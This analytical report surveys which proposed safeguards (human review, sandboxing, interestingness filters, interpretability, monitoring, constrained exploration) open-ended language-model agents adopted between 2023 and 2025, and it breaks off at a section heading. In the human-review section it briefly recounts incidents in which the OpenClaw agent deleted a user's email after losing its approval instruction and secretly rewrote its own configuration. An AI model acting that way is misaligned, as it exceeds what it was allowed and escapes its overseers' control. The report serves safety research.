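# Which Proposed Safeguards Open-Ended Language-Model Agents Adopted, 2023 to 2025

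## How open-ended language-model agents work and what counts as a safeguard

An open-ended language-model agent uses a large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, to choose its own next task, program or experiment, and builds on its earlier results. Its developer gives it a place to work and a broad direction but usually no final goal. One such agent explores the video game Minecraft and sets its own tasks there. Another designs and runs machine-learning experiments, then writes papers on the results. The idea predates language models. The term "open-ended" became prominent in the 1990s in artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the inventiveness of biological evolution in software. Language models made the idea more practical because a model trained on a large amount of human writing can propose sensible changes and estimate which results people would value.

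Open-ended language-model agents are attractive because nobody can list beforehand what they will produce, but this also makes them hard to supervise. From 2020 on, researchers proposed safeguards for them, including human review, isolation of the generated code, filters on what the agent attempts, and tools for understanding what it does. Developers published a series of working systems between 2023 and 2025. Determining whether those systems used the safeguards requires some knowledge of how such systems work and a rule for what evidence is enough to show that a safeguard was present.

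### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, gives a definition of open-endedness that later safety work also uses. An observer, usually a person, watches the series of artifacts a system produces, such as programs, papers, skills or game strategies, and tries to predict the next ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable. They are novel if there are always later ones that are harder to predict, and learnable if seeing more of the earlier ones helps the observer predict the later ones. The paper gives the example of a student who follows another lab's research and keeps finding more surprising papers, even though reading the old ones makes each new one easier to predict.

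Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's loss, that is, how badly a prediction of artifact number $T$ turns out when the observer has seen only the first $t$ artifacts. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance. Novelty requires

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any future artifact, and a still less predictable one comes after it. The very next artifact need not be harder, as long as some later one is. Learnability requires

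$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Take an invented case in which the expected loss is simply $T-t$.

| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on artifact 4 | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The loss rises along each row and keeps rising beyond the edge of the table, so the system is novel. The loss falls down each column, so the system is also learnable. A television that shows uniform random noise is not novel, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, every future frame is equally unpredictable and the loss stays the same along the row (3, 3, 3). If somebody keeps switching the television to channels with arbitrary new statistics, the system is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer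 predict the next one.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer, since an aircraft design that teaches an engineering student something would only baffle a mouse. It also depends on the time horizon. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, is open-ended for about one month of training, after which novelty levels off. A language model on its own is not open-ended under their definition, because it learned from a fixed body of data that an observer could in principle model completely. Hughes and colleagues count the Minecraft agent Voyager and the mathematics system FunSearch as open-ended, though on informal grounds. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a safety paper that adopts the same definition, places current agents on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended ones, which is the sensible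 way to classify the systems of 2023 to 2025.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to the two conditions because an agent can go on producing novel and learnable behaviour without learning anything that improves its performance. They instead measure how much information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that amount growing in proportion to time. A row of eight slot machines does not qualify, because identifying the best machine takes at most three bits, however long the agent plays. This definition is more precise, but they have worked it out only for slot-machine problems, so it gives no ready test for a program that writes papers. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, two settings with higher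 rates of novelty produced simpler artifacts (0.63 and 0.60 on a combined complexity score) than a setting with a modest share of highly novel artifacts (0.73). This result counts against using novelty alone, which Hughes and colleagues do not do. Zhu and Van Roy's objection does apply to Hughes and colleagues' definition, so meeting that definition is not evidence of growing ability.

The definition also has no term for harm. Sheth and colleagues add one by defining the risk of a future artifact as its expected harm given what the observer knows at time $t$. They call the artifact acceptably safe if that risk stays under a chosen threshold. A safety certificate then fails when an early artifact passes and a later one exceeds the threshold. The rows of the table show why this is likely: an observer who stops looking after artifact 1 predicts later artifacts less and less accurately. The columns,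 which Sheth and colleagues emphasize less, show that an observer who keeps looking predicts more accurately. So a single check before the run becomes less reliable as the run continues, but repeated checks during the run can still work for as long as people understand the artifacts they are checking.

### One cycle of Voyager

An example shows where such checks could go. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a game with no set goal in which players gather materials and craft better and better tools. Voyager sends text to GPT-4 over the internet and receives text back, but never changes the model's weights. It repeats the following cycle.

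1. The program sends GPT-4 a description of the agent's situation (inventory, equipment, nearby blocks and creatures, health, position) with lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. GPT-4 replies with one next task. This component is the automatic curriculum.
2. A second prompt gives GPT-4 the task and the most relevant programs from earlier successes, up to five of them, and asks for a new program that will carry the task out.
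3. The program runs in the game through Mineflayer, a JavaScript library that controls a Minecraft character. The game returns messages such as a note that seven more iron ingots are needed, and the code interpreter returns any errors.
4. A separate GPT-4 instance receives the task and the agent's new state. It answers whether the task succeeded and, if not, what to do differently. This is the evaluator, which Wang and colleagues call the critic.
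5. After a failure, the messages, errors and criticism go into the next request for code. Voyager allows four rounds in all, then records the task as failed and asks for another one. It may come back to the failed task later.
6. After a success, the program joins the skill library, which is Voyager's archive. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a short description of the program, and a numerical encoding of that description lets the agent find it again.

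In one example, GPT-4 wrote code to craft an "acacia axe". Minecraft has no such item, and the interpreter returned an error. In the next round, GPT-4 wrote code for a wooden axe made of acacia planks.

Safeguards could be added at several points in the cycle. A person or a filter could reject the task after step 1. Between steps 2 and 3, someone could read the code before it runs, and during step 3 an isolated environment could limit what the code can access. The evaluator in step 4 could test for damage as well as success. Before step 6, a person could decide whether to add the program to the library, and people could review the library and the logs at any later time.

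The step that adds a program to the library is especially important because later programs call earlier ones. Wang and colleagues report that their critic sometimes errs. For example, it did not recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. An error like this makes the agent repeat a task it has already completed. If the critic instead accepted a failed attempt, the agent would store a faulty program and build on it.

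Wang and colleagues put people into two of these places in a demonstration where the agent built a house and a portal. Humans did the critic's job, and they also took over the curriculum by breaking the building work into steps. Wang and colleagues used people because the version of GPT-4 available to them could not see images, not for safety reasons. Still, the demonstration shows that the design had room for a human reviewer. Ordinary runs had none, and the paper presents the absence of human intervention as an achievement.

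### The systems

Developers have built four families of agent on some version of this cycle. *Game-world agents and task curricula* choose what an agent should learn or do next in a simulated world. Besides Voyager, the main early example is *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which uses a language model to identify which of the tasks within an agent's reach people would find interesting. *Automated scientists* generate research ideas, test or debate them and report the results. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a broad direction and a small piece of working code. It proposes ideas, edits and runs the code, writes and reviews a paper, and can add the result to an archive used to generate the next round of ideas.

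*Evolutionary code search* is narrower because people fix the goal and leave open only how to reach it. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, in which the user supplies the problem and a scoring function. The language model receives two earlier programs, sorted by score, and writes a third. The evaluator runs the new program, and if it is correct, it goes into a database that supplies programs for later rounds. The search repeats this cycle about a million times. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, in the same terms, with deterministic code as the evaluator. *Self-modifying agents* use the same kind of search to rewrite their own program, but the language model's weights stay unchanged.

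The systems appear below in order of date. The months given for AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve are those of their papers, as listed in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026).

- May 2023: Voyager sets itself tasks in Minecraft and stores the programs that work.
- June 2023: OMNI steers an agent's training towards tasks that a language model rates as interesting.
- December 2023: FunSearch evolves short programs for open problems in mathematics and computing.
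- May 2024: OMNI-EPIC extends OMNI by writing new simulated tasks as code.
- August 2024: The AI Scientist takes machine-learning ideas from proposal to finished paper.
- February 2025: Google's AI co-scientist generates research hypotheses and has copies of a model debate them.
- April 2025: The AI Scientist-v2 does without the starting code that people wrote for the first version.
- April 2025: The Self-Improving Coding Agent edits its own code to do better on programming tests.
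- May 2025: The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the variants.
- June 2025: AlphaEvolve applies evolutionary code search to mathematics and to Google's computing systems.
- 2025: OpenEvolve offers an open-source program on the AlphaEvolve pattern.
- September 2025: ShinkaEvolve, also open-source, rejects candidate programs that are not novel enough.

### Four safeguards

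In this comparison, a safeguard is any measure that could prevent, limit or expose harm from what an agent does or produces, even if developers built the measure for another purpose. Several of these measures began as ways to get better results.

**Human review** covers two arrangements. Under *prior approval*, a person must agree before the system acts or keeps a result. Under *later inspection*, people read the logs or results after the system has acted. Lu and colleagues describe later inspection when they write that the papers and experiment files let people judge the findings afterwards. Sheth and colleagues retell two incidents, both involving the personal assistant agent OpenClaw, that show how each arrangement can fail. In one, the agent had an instruction to ask before acting on a user's email. A routine that condensed the agent's working text when it grew too long dropped the instruction,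 and the agent began deleting messages. In the other, an OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. An approval rule that exists only as a sentence in a prompt is therefore much weaker than code that stops and waits for a person, and later inspection offers little protection if nobody looks for two weeks.

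A **sandbox** is an isolated environment that limits generated code's access to files, the network, running time and storage. It may limit only some of these. FunSearch discards programs that exceed set limits on time and memory, which guards against runaway code but does not by itself restrict access to files or the network. Minecraft limits what the character can do, but the JavaScript that controls the character runs on an ordinary computer, so the game alone does not sandbox that code. Some families of agents are harder to sandbox than others. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve by default obtain each candidate from a single model request, with no tools for running code. The model's output does nothing until the evaluator executes it, so isolating the evaluator addresses most of the danger. The AI Scientist repeatedly edits and reruns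 code and searches the literature online, so its sandbox would need to allow some network access.

An **interestingness filter** is a language model that rates whether a proposed task or idea is new and worthwhile, and the system uses that rating to decide whether to keep it. OMNI's filter multiplies the sampling weight of a "boring" task by 0.001 rather than forbidding it. Suppose an agent could make equal progress on 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones. It would spend about 14 per cent of its attempts on the interesting tasks without the filter, and over 99 per cent with it. The AI Scientist scores its own ideas for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, then drops any that are too close to published work. These filters steer a search away from trivial tasks and ideas. Because a dangerous idea can be very interesting, they count as a safeguard only to the extent that what people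 find worthwhile is also safe.

**Interpretability** also needs to be split into two kinds. *Readable output* means that people can read the code or text a system produces, which can be useful. For example, one FunSearch program raised a known lower bound in combinatorics from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and when Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the code, they noticed a symmetry that helped them raise the bound further. *Model-internal interpretability* means analysing what happens inside the neural network, such as which internal features were active when the model chose a task. Wang and colleagues could not have done this with GPT-4 because they could only send it text and receive text back. A model's written reasoning counts as readable output, because people can read it without knowing whether the network reached its answer that way.

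### Reported, shipped, measured

The evidence that a system has a safeguard varies widely in strength, so this report sorts it into three grades. A safeguard is *reported* if the paper says the system used it. It is *shipped* if the released code has it switched on by default, not if users must find and enable it. It is *measured* if an experiment tested its effect, usually by comparing runs with and without it. The grades are not cumulative, since a team can measure a safeguard that it never ships, or ship one that its paper leaves out. The measured effect may also have nothing to do with harm. For example, the Voyager paper tested the agent without its critic, but measured the number of items discovered.

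Each grade of evidence has a weakness. A report gives only its authors' account. Released code may differ from the code that produced the published results, and if a developer releases no code, outsiders cannot check whether a safeguard was on by default. An experiment covers only the tasks and models it used, and because agents change quickly, its results may not hold for later versions.

A paper that does not mention a sandbox may describe an agent that ran without one, or it may come from a laboratory that runs every job in an isolated container and did not think to say so. The FunSearch paper mentions time and memory limits only in a parenthesis about discarding incorrect programs, and a slightly shorter version might have left them out. Companies may also review a project internally and publish nothing about it. A claim that a safeguard was absent therefore needs either a statement in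 the paper that it was not used or released code that lacks it. Even the code is not conclusive, since whoever ran it may have put it inside their own sandbox. If a paper does not mention a safeguard and no code is available, the accurate entry is "not mentioned".

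## What researchers recommended from 2020 to 2025

Most of the safety recommendations from these years come from four papers that appeared between June 2020 and February 2025. Few are specific enough for a developer to know which part of the system to change and what the new part should accept or reject. A 2019 essay had already raised most of the worries that the four papers try to answer.

### Before language-model agents

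Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, argued that the fastest route to general artificial intelligence may be an algorithm that designs its own neural networks, learning rules and training environments. He also thought this route more dangerous than building a system piece by piece. A researcher might combine the right parts with enough computing power and find out only afterwards that a runaway process had begun. The designer would also have less control over the resulting system's values. An algorithm that imitated natural selection, for instance, could favour deceit and violence, because those traits help an agent survive in a competitive simulated world. The system would probably also be a very large black box, and people would need to understand it as soon as it became powerful.

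In his 2019 essay, Clune advises researchers in this area to do their own safety research, stay in constant contact with safety researchers and take precautions, though he doesn't name any. The essay describes the risks but gives very little guidance on what to build.

A year later, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explained more exactly where experimenters can lose control, by separating three levels of incentive. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter actually wants, including the unspoken wish that nobody comes to harm. The *explicit incentives* are what the algorithm rewards. The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents pursue once they can learn for themselves. The paper's main illustration is evolution. If someone had started evolution to produce a benevolent intelligence, that would be the ideal objective. The explicit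 incentives would be survival and reproduction, and the agent incentives would be food, sex, love and the many other things people pursue. These levels easily diverge. For example, people use birth control, and in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than hunger does.

In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is close to the ideal objective. If you want an accurate classifier, you reward accuracy. Even this can fail. An imagined robot vacuum, rewarded for collecting dirt, punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. The gap between incentive and objective is wider in open-ended search, because the explicit incentive is only a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy.

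The scheme only partly fits Voyager, the Minecraft agent. Voyager's developers wrote its explicit incentives into the prompt that proposes tasks and the critic that judges them. Ecoffet and colleagues expected agent incentives to emerge during the search, but Voyager never changes GPT-4's weights, so any tendencies the model has came from OpenAI's training. The 2020 proposals were meant for systems that evolve their own neural networks. Some of them no longer serve a purpose, or become easier to carry out, when the system writes programs with an already trained language model.

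Human input is the most usable of these proposals. A person could choose which candidates survive, change the incentives during the run, stop an agent before it does harm, or continue breeding the results by hand. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that combined human selection with an automatic search for novelty. Human selection made the search more efficient, but the experiment did not establish whether it also makes the search safer.

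They warn that human input can be "intractably expensive", and a rough calculation for FunSearch, a later system, supports this. FunSearch runs its cycle about a million times. At one minute per program, a reviewer would need about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Reading one program in a thousand would take about 17 hours but leave 99.9% of the programs unread.

To avoid having people judge every result, they suggested a learned preference model. People compare a limited number of results, and the model learns to predict their preferences and judges the rest. Researchers had already used the technique on agents with fixed goals, so a developer could have tried it in 2020. Its value as a safeguard depends on the question people answer when they compare results. If they pick the more impressive result, the model learns to favour impressive results, including dangerous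 ones.

*Selective discovery* means finding the good parts of a search space without ever testing a catastrophic candidate. Ecoffet and colleagues describe two benchmarks for it. The easier one asks an algorithm to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that drives the robot into a wall. The harder one uses a map of niches, where each niche holds the best solution of its kind. The algorithm receives lists of wanted and forbidden niches, and must fill the wanted ones with high-scoring solutions without ever producing a high-scoring solution for a forbidden one. It might do this by avoiding niches that are similar in meaning to the forbidden ones.

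Selective discovery is difficult because a search normally identifies bad candidates by trying them. In 2020 the candidates were mostly neural networks, which nobody can read. A language-model agent writes its candidates as programs or plain text, so a person or a second model can examine each one before it runs. Selective discovery therefore became more practical after 2023 than Ecoffet and colleagues had reason to expect, although reading a program won't reveal all its effects.

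In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues wanted *automatic interpretability*, meaning software that could explain unfamiliar neural networks. They worried that an open-ended search would invent new kinds of network faster than people could analyse them by hand. They concede that the problem is hard to state formally and offer no method, suggesting only that researchers try existing techniques on current agents. Readable code doesn't meet this request, which was for ways to interpret a model's internals.

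The remaining suggestions are experiments. One is to run a search for a while, copy it and let the copies continue with different random numbers, to see how far they drift apart. Developers could use the result to judge how much a safety check on one run reveals about the next, and anyone with a working system and enough computing time could do the experiment. Another is to train agents in a crude simulator and move them to a more accurate one, as a substitute that takes fewer resources than releasing them into the real world.

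Ecoffet and colleagues say they offer "few confident recommendations" because the subject was new and the evidence mixed. Breeders tamed foxes within 30 generations, which suggests that people can steer the products of an open-ended process. But when Australia released cane toads to solve an ecological problem, the toads failed to solve it and caused another. It would be unfair to fault later developers for ignoring instructions that this paper never gave, but they could have used human selection, preference models and the easier benchmark.

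### Licences, committees and restricted tools

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave the first concrete list of recommendations, motivated by concerns about chemistry and biology. It considers agents that plan experiments, search databases and operate laboratory tools. Most of these agents pursue objectives that users set, so they are less open-ended than Voyager. The hazards are also more physical, since a poor choice of tool can cause an explosion.

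Some recommendations concerned people and institutions. Users would take a course, pass a test and obtain a licence. The system would record every session under the licence number, and auditors would read the logs and revoke the licences of irresponsible users. Researchers would submit their plans to a committee modelled on the boards that approve clinical studies. An independent board would check developers at several stages. None of this is technically hard, but a developer can't do it alone, because somebody has to issue the licences. Licensing would also do little to control who uses open-source code, since anyone can download and run it.

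Tang and colleagues also suggest safeguards that need no new institution. One is to restrict what the agent can do, such as letting a coding agent read files but not write them. Another is a standard "safety check" before an agent uses a dangerous tool, and possibly the consent of a group of human experts before each request to such a tool. They also want "critic" models to check the main system's output for errors, biases and harmful recommendations. Voyager has a critic too, but it only decides whether the agent completed the task.

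Expert consent works if dangerous requests are rare and easy to recognise, as when an agent orders a chemical. It works less well for an agent whose only tool is a code interpreter, because every step could be a dangerous request. Someone would first have to decide which programs need approval, and Tang and colleagues don't say how.

They also describe safeguards that science agents already had. ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, had a tool that reviewed users' requests to keep the agent from making hazardous chemicals. CLAIRify limited the order of steps in an experiment and, to prevent spills, the movements of a robot that carried vials. SciGuard was an agent built specifically to control risk, and it came with a test of whether models refuse malicious requests. By the end of 2023, developers had built safeguards into some science agents, though these agents were goal-directed.

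The ChemCrow filter inspects users' requests, but an open-ended agent sets its own tasks, so there may be no request to inspect. The filter would have to come after the automatic curriculum and check the tasks the agent proposes. In a related recommendation, Tang and colleagues ask developers to assess an agent's actions as well as its outputs, since the same action can be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another.

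The paper contains no experiment, so it gives no evidence about how well the measures work or what drawbacks they have. Later writers treated it mainly as a statement of principle. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) cites it for the view that safeguarding should come before capability. The survey also cites a more drastic idea from Bengio and colleagues, a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it, which would replace open-ended agents rather than make them safer.

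### Safety as a minimum specification

In June 2024 Hughes and colleagues added a section on safety to their argument that superhuman intelligence requires open-endedness. They sort the risks by how knowledge passes between people and machines:

- An AI system may create things with both peaceful and harmful uses, or cause damage while it acts in the world. The remedies they mention come from reinforcement learning: safe exploration, which keeps an agent away from dangerous states while it learns, and penalties for large side effects.
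- People may stop understanding what the system creates. Hughes and colleagues hope for interpretability tools that work automatically, or for systems whose purpose includes teaching their observers.
- People may understand the artifacts and still be unable to steer the system, because there is often no clear objective to adjust. Here they suggest keeping people in the loop and having the system draw attention to results that are unexpected and possibly important.
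- Society may adapt too slowly, so governments should prepare to change rules quickly and after the fact.
- The whole arrangement of people and machines may fail even though each part seems safe.

They argue that solutions to these problems are "minimum specifications" for an open-ended system worth building. The argument is strongest for the problem of keeping artifacts understandable to people. Under their definition, a system is no longer open-ended for people once its artifacts become too complex for them to follow. Such a system is unsafe and also fails at its purpose, so even a developer who cares only about results has a reason to prevent this.

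But the argument doesn't cover the whole list. A system that designs better and better poisons and explains each one clearly is novel and learnable, so it meets the definition of open-endedness. A developer would need a separate reason, and a separate mechanism, to stop it.

These suggestions give developers little practical instruction, since most refer to other people's research programmes. Work on automated interpretability had begun by 2024, and OpenAI researchers had used language models to explain individual neurons, but the technique requires access to the network's internals, which Voyager's developers, for example, lacked. The suggestion that a system flag unexpected results is more practical, because a developer could already ask a second model to pick out surprising log entries for a person to read.

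### Oversight, limits and budgets

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues compiled the longest list of remedies in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (February 2025). They revised and retitled the paper in 2026.

Some of the oversight advice is ready to use. Developers can have a person watch new artifacts, step in when one is unsafe, and decide which ones later rounds may use. To save effort, a monitor that is cheap to run could check everything and pass suspicious cases to a more expensive model or to a person, though developers would still have to choose what counts as suspicious. For results too complex for people to judge, Sheth and colleagues suggest methods still under research, such as having two models debate a result in front of a judge.

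They also recommend that the agent reason in natural language, which they claim makes it "inherently interpretable". This claim is too strong, because people can read the agent's written reasoning without learning how the model produced it. They separately recommend tools that examine a model's inner representations.

One proposal would use a second open-ended system to search for harmful artifacts in advance, and a monitor to stop the main system if its output came too close to any of them. This would require someone to produce and store a collection of the artifacts the safeguard is meant to prevent, which may be acceptable for harmful text but plainly isn't for pathogens.

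*Constrained exploration* means keeping the search within a fixed distance of what people know to be safe. If $S$ is the set of known safe artifacts, $d$ a measure of distance and $\delta$ the limit, the system may keep artifact $a$ only if

$$\min_{s\in S} d(a,s)\le\delta.$$

For a robot arm, $d$ could be a difference in joint angles. For programs, it is unclear what $d$ should be, because a command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes a user's home folder. Sheth and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge novelty in complex domains, but the safety of the limit would then depend on that model's judgement.

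If $S$ stays fixed, the search eventually exhausts the permitted region and stops producing anything new. If every accepted artifact joins $S$, the region grows with each step, and after a hundred steps the system can be a hundred times the permitted distance from where it began. Constrained exploration therefore still needs a reviewer to check what enters $S$.

A *complexity budget* would limit artifacts to what people can understand, and developers would adjust it over time. Sheth and colleagues give no unit for complexity. A cap on program length would be simple to add, but a short program can be harder to follow than a long one. Fixed rules are easier to implement. A developer can forbid certain actions outright, or write general principles for a language model to interpret, and let the system explore anything else.

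Developers usually give a model its safety training once, while an open-ended system keeps changing. Sheth and colleagues therefore propose *adaptive alignment*, in which training continues as the system and people's preferences change, though they admit that existing methods do not cope well with long-term feedback. The proposal assumes that the developer can retrain the model, but anyone building on a model like GPT-4 through a text interface can change little beyond the prompts and the surrounding code.

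They recommend continuous evaluation for the same reason. Tests should become harder as the system improves, and testers should attack the whole system, for instance by building an environment designed to elicit unsafe behaviour. A team could start the attacks immediately, but no benchmark with adjustable difficulty existed for open-ended systems, and the paper doesn't supply one.

These papers say little about isolating generated code, although it is ordinary engineering practice. Sheth and colleagues mention "sand-boxed" generation inside faithful simulations of the world, and Tang and colleagues want simulated laboratories. Neither group describes the simpler option of a container with no network connection and limited access to files.

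### A safety judgement that expires

The case for continuous checking rests on the idea that a safety judgement goes out of date. In the 2026 revision, Sheth and colleagues turned it into a formula based on their risk threshold. Write $R_t(T)$ for the expected harm of artifact $T$ as judged at time $t$, and $\varepsilon$ for the threshold. The judgement fails to carry over if

$$R_t(T)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad R_t(T')>\varepsilon \quad\text{for some later } T'.$$

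Suppose the worst artifact would do 100 units of damage and the observer accepts an expected damage of 1. If artifact 5 has a 0.5 per cent chance of being harmful, its expected damage is 0.5 and it passes. If artifact 50 has a 3 per cent chance, its expected damage is 3 and it fails, and the approval of artifact 5 is no reason to approve it.

The formula defines what it means for a judgement to expire, but it doesn't show that novelty makes judgements expire. That would also require less predictable artifacts to carry more expected harm. This is plausible in virology, where some possible results are terrible, but a system could write stranger and stranger poems for ever without crossing any sensible threshold. Developers also can't use the formula to work out when a judgement will expire, because nobody knows how to calculate $R_t$ for an artifact unlike anything seen before.

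The February 2025 version argues only in words that tests of a system's alignment at one time become outdated as the system evolves. It does contain a short derivation about predictability. Lower loss on an artifact corresponds to a higher probability given by the observer, so the paper concludes that there is always a later artifact with a lower expected probability. This link between loss and probability holds for single predictions but not for averages. Suppose the observer always gives artifact A a probability of 0.5, and gives artifact B either 0.99 or 0.1 with equal chance. With the usual logarithmic loss, B has both a higher average loss (1.16 against 0.69) and a higher average probability (0.545 against 0.5). The error doesn't matter in practice, because rising loss is enough to make forecasts of safety unreliable.

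The 2026 revision also adds cases from that year involving the OpenClaw assistant, and it cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which all appeared after February 2025. Two tables in the revision compare open-ended systems with other AI agents. The recommended measures they list were already in the 2025 text: continuous oversight, limits that adapt, tests of the whole process and early termination of a bad run. A developer working in spring 2025 therefore had nearly all the practical advice, but not the formula or the real incidents.

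### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also claim that an open-ended system faces an "impossible triangle" of speed (the rate at which it produces artifacts), novelty (how different each artifact is) and safety (how well the system keeps to its constraints). They write in the caption to their diagram that the three cannot all hold at once, but in the text they write more cautiously that pursuing two of them "often compromises the third".

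The 2025 paper supports its position only with examples and has no derivation or experiment. In its examples, drug discovery should put safety first and accept slower, less adventurous search, games and art can put novelty first, and self-driving vehicles need speed and can do with less novelty. These priorities are reasonable, but they describe what people should want in each field and don't show that a system couldn't have safety, speed and novelty together.

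A derivation is possible if safety depends on people reading every artifact. Let the system produce $r$ artifacts an hour, let each take $h$ hours to review, and let there be $k$ reviewers. They keep up only if

$$r\,h\le k.$$

Three reviewers who each spend half an hour per artifact can review six artifacts an hour. If more novel artifacts take two hours each, they can review only three every two hours. When the system produces artifacts faster than they can review them, the developer must slow it down, accept less novelty or let some artifacts through unread.

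The trade-off disappears when the assumptions change. More reviewers raise $k$. Automatic checks reduce $h$, and for some checks $h$ doesn't depend on novelty. FunSearch's evaluator runs familiar and unfamiliar programs in the same way, and a blocked network connection is unavailable to both. So the trade-off describes human review fairly well but isolation poorly. Sheth and colleagues assert it as a general law about open-ended systems without arguing for it. Ecoffet and colleagues were more careful in 2020, when they left open whether the tension between creativity and control has a good resolution.

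The 2025 paper ends with three opposing views and does not directly answer any of them, though earlier passages are relevant to each. The first is that heavy constraints would stifle the field. Sheth and colleagues write earlier in the paper that a system under fixed rules can still explore everything the rules permit. This answers the objection well for rules but less well for complexity budgets, which restrict the entire search.

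The authors generally argue that developers should build safety in from the start, though others think this work can wait because current systems are too weak to cause great harm. In February 2025 the authors had little evidence of actual harm. By 2026 they could cite the OpenClaw assistant that began deleting a user's messages. The damage was modest, but the incident suggests that "large harm" is the wrong threshold for starting safety work. Limits on tools take little effort, and the case for them doesn't depend on predicting a catastrophe.

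Some people hold that open-ended systems are uncontrollable by nature and that safeguards are futile. This objection has force against adaptive alignment but much less against a sandbox, because people may still be able to cut off a system's network access or stop it even if they can't steer it towards good results.

### Interestingness filters

None of these five works recommends protecting against harm with a filter that checks only whether a task is new and worthwhile. Clune treated interestingness as a search problem, asking how an algorithm that generates training environments could produce ones that people find interesting or that lead to intelligence useful for real problems. He discussed this well apart from his safety section. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed models of human preference, which could cover safety if people judged safety. Tang and colleagues' critic models check for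 harm rather than interestingness.

Hughes and colleagues come closest. In their section on safety, they write of "open-endedness from human feedback" and cite OMNI while discussing how people can guide a system at all. A few lines later they write of directing systems towards "not just the safe artifacts, but the interesting and useful artifacts", which treats safe and interesting as separate qualities.

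Sheth and colleagues list the interestingness model as a possible source of failure. Its judgments of what is interesting may differ from people's, or it may limit the search to a narrow range, and people may fail to notice that complicated results are useless. Sheth and colleagues do suggest training a system to absorb human notions of "safety and interestingness", again treating the two as separate. A developer who adds an interestingness filter has therefore adopted a search aid that one research group discussed as part of safety. For the filter to be a safeguard, it would also have to check for harm.

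### How ready the proposals were

The last column of the table lists which of the twelve systems released between May 2023 and September 2025 came out after each proposal. The dates show only what a developer could have read before publishing, and a system released two months after a paper was probably almost finished when the paper appeared.

| Proposal | Source and date | Could a developer implement it as written? | Systems it preceded |
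|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety research and precautions | Clune, May 2019 | No. He names no mechanism. | All twelve |
| People select candidates or stop an agent | Ecoffet and colleagues, June 2020 | Yes on a small scale. How much to review is left open. | All twelve |
| A preference model guides the search | Ecoffet and colleagues, June 2020 | Partly. The technique existed, but a safety version needs human judgements about safety. | All twelve |
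| Selective discovery | Ecoffet and colleagues, June 2020 | As a benchmark, yes. As a safeguard, no. | All twelve |
| Automatic interpretability of new networks | Ecoffet and colleagues, June 2020 | No. It was a research goal. | All twelve |
| Restricted tools and actions | Tang and colleagues, February 2024 | Yes. | OMNI-EPIC and later systems |
| Expert consent before dangerous tool requests | Tang and colleagues, February 2024 | Yes, once someone lists the dangerous requests. | OMNI-EPIC and later systems |
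| Critic models that look for harm | Tang and colleagues, February 2024 | Partly. The developer must define harm for the domain. | OMNI-EPIC and later systems |
| User licences, audits and review boards | Tang and colleagues, February 2024 | Not alone. They need outside institutions. | OMNI-EPIC and later systems |
| Unexpected results flagged for people | Hughes and colleagues, June 2024 | Partly. They set the aim and give no method. | The AI Scientist and later systems |
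| Systems that explain themselves or teach observers | Hughes and colleagues, June 2024 | No. It was a research goal. | The AI Scientist and later systems |
| People decide which artifacts feed later rounds | Sheth and colleagues, February 2025 | Yes, at a rate people can manage. | The AI Scientist-v2 and later systems |
| Layered monitoring, from cheap to expensive | Sheth and colleagues, February 2025 | Mostly. The developer must choose when to pass a case up. | The AI Scientist-v2 and later systems |
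| Constrained exploration | Sheth and colleagues, February 2025 | In simple domains. Programs lack a suitable measure of distance. | The AI Scientist-v2 and later systems |
| Complexity budget | Sheth and colleagues, February 2025 | No. It has no unit, and a length cap is a crude substitute. | The AI Scientist-v2 and later systems |
| Adaptive alignment | Sheth and colleagues, February 2025 | No. Suitable methods did not exist. | The AI Scientist-v2 and later systems |
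| Continuous evaluation and attacks on the whole system | Sheth and colleagues, February 2025 | The attacks, yes. The adjustable benchmark, no. | The AI Scientist-v2 and later systems |

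## What the papers on game worlds and task curricula report

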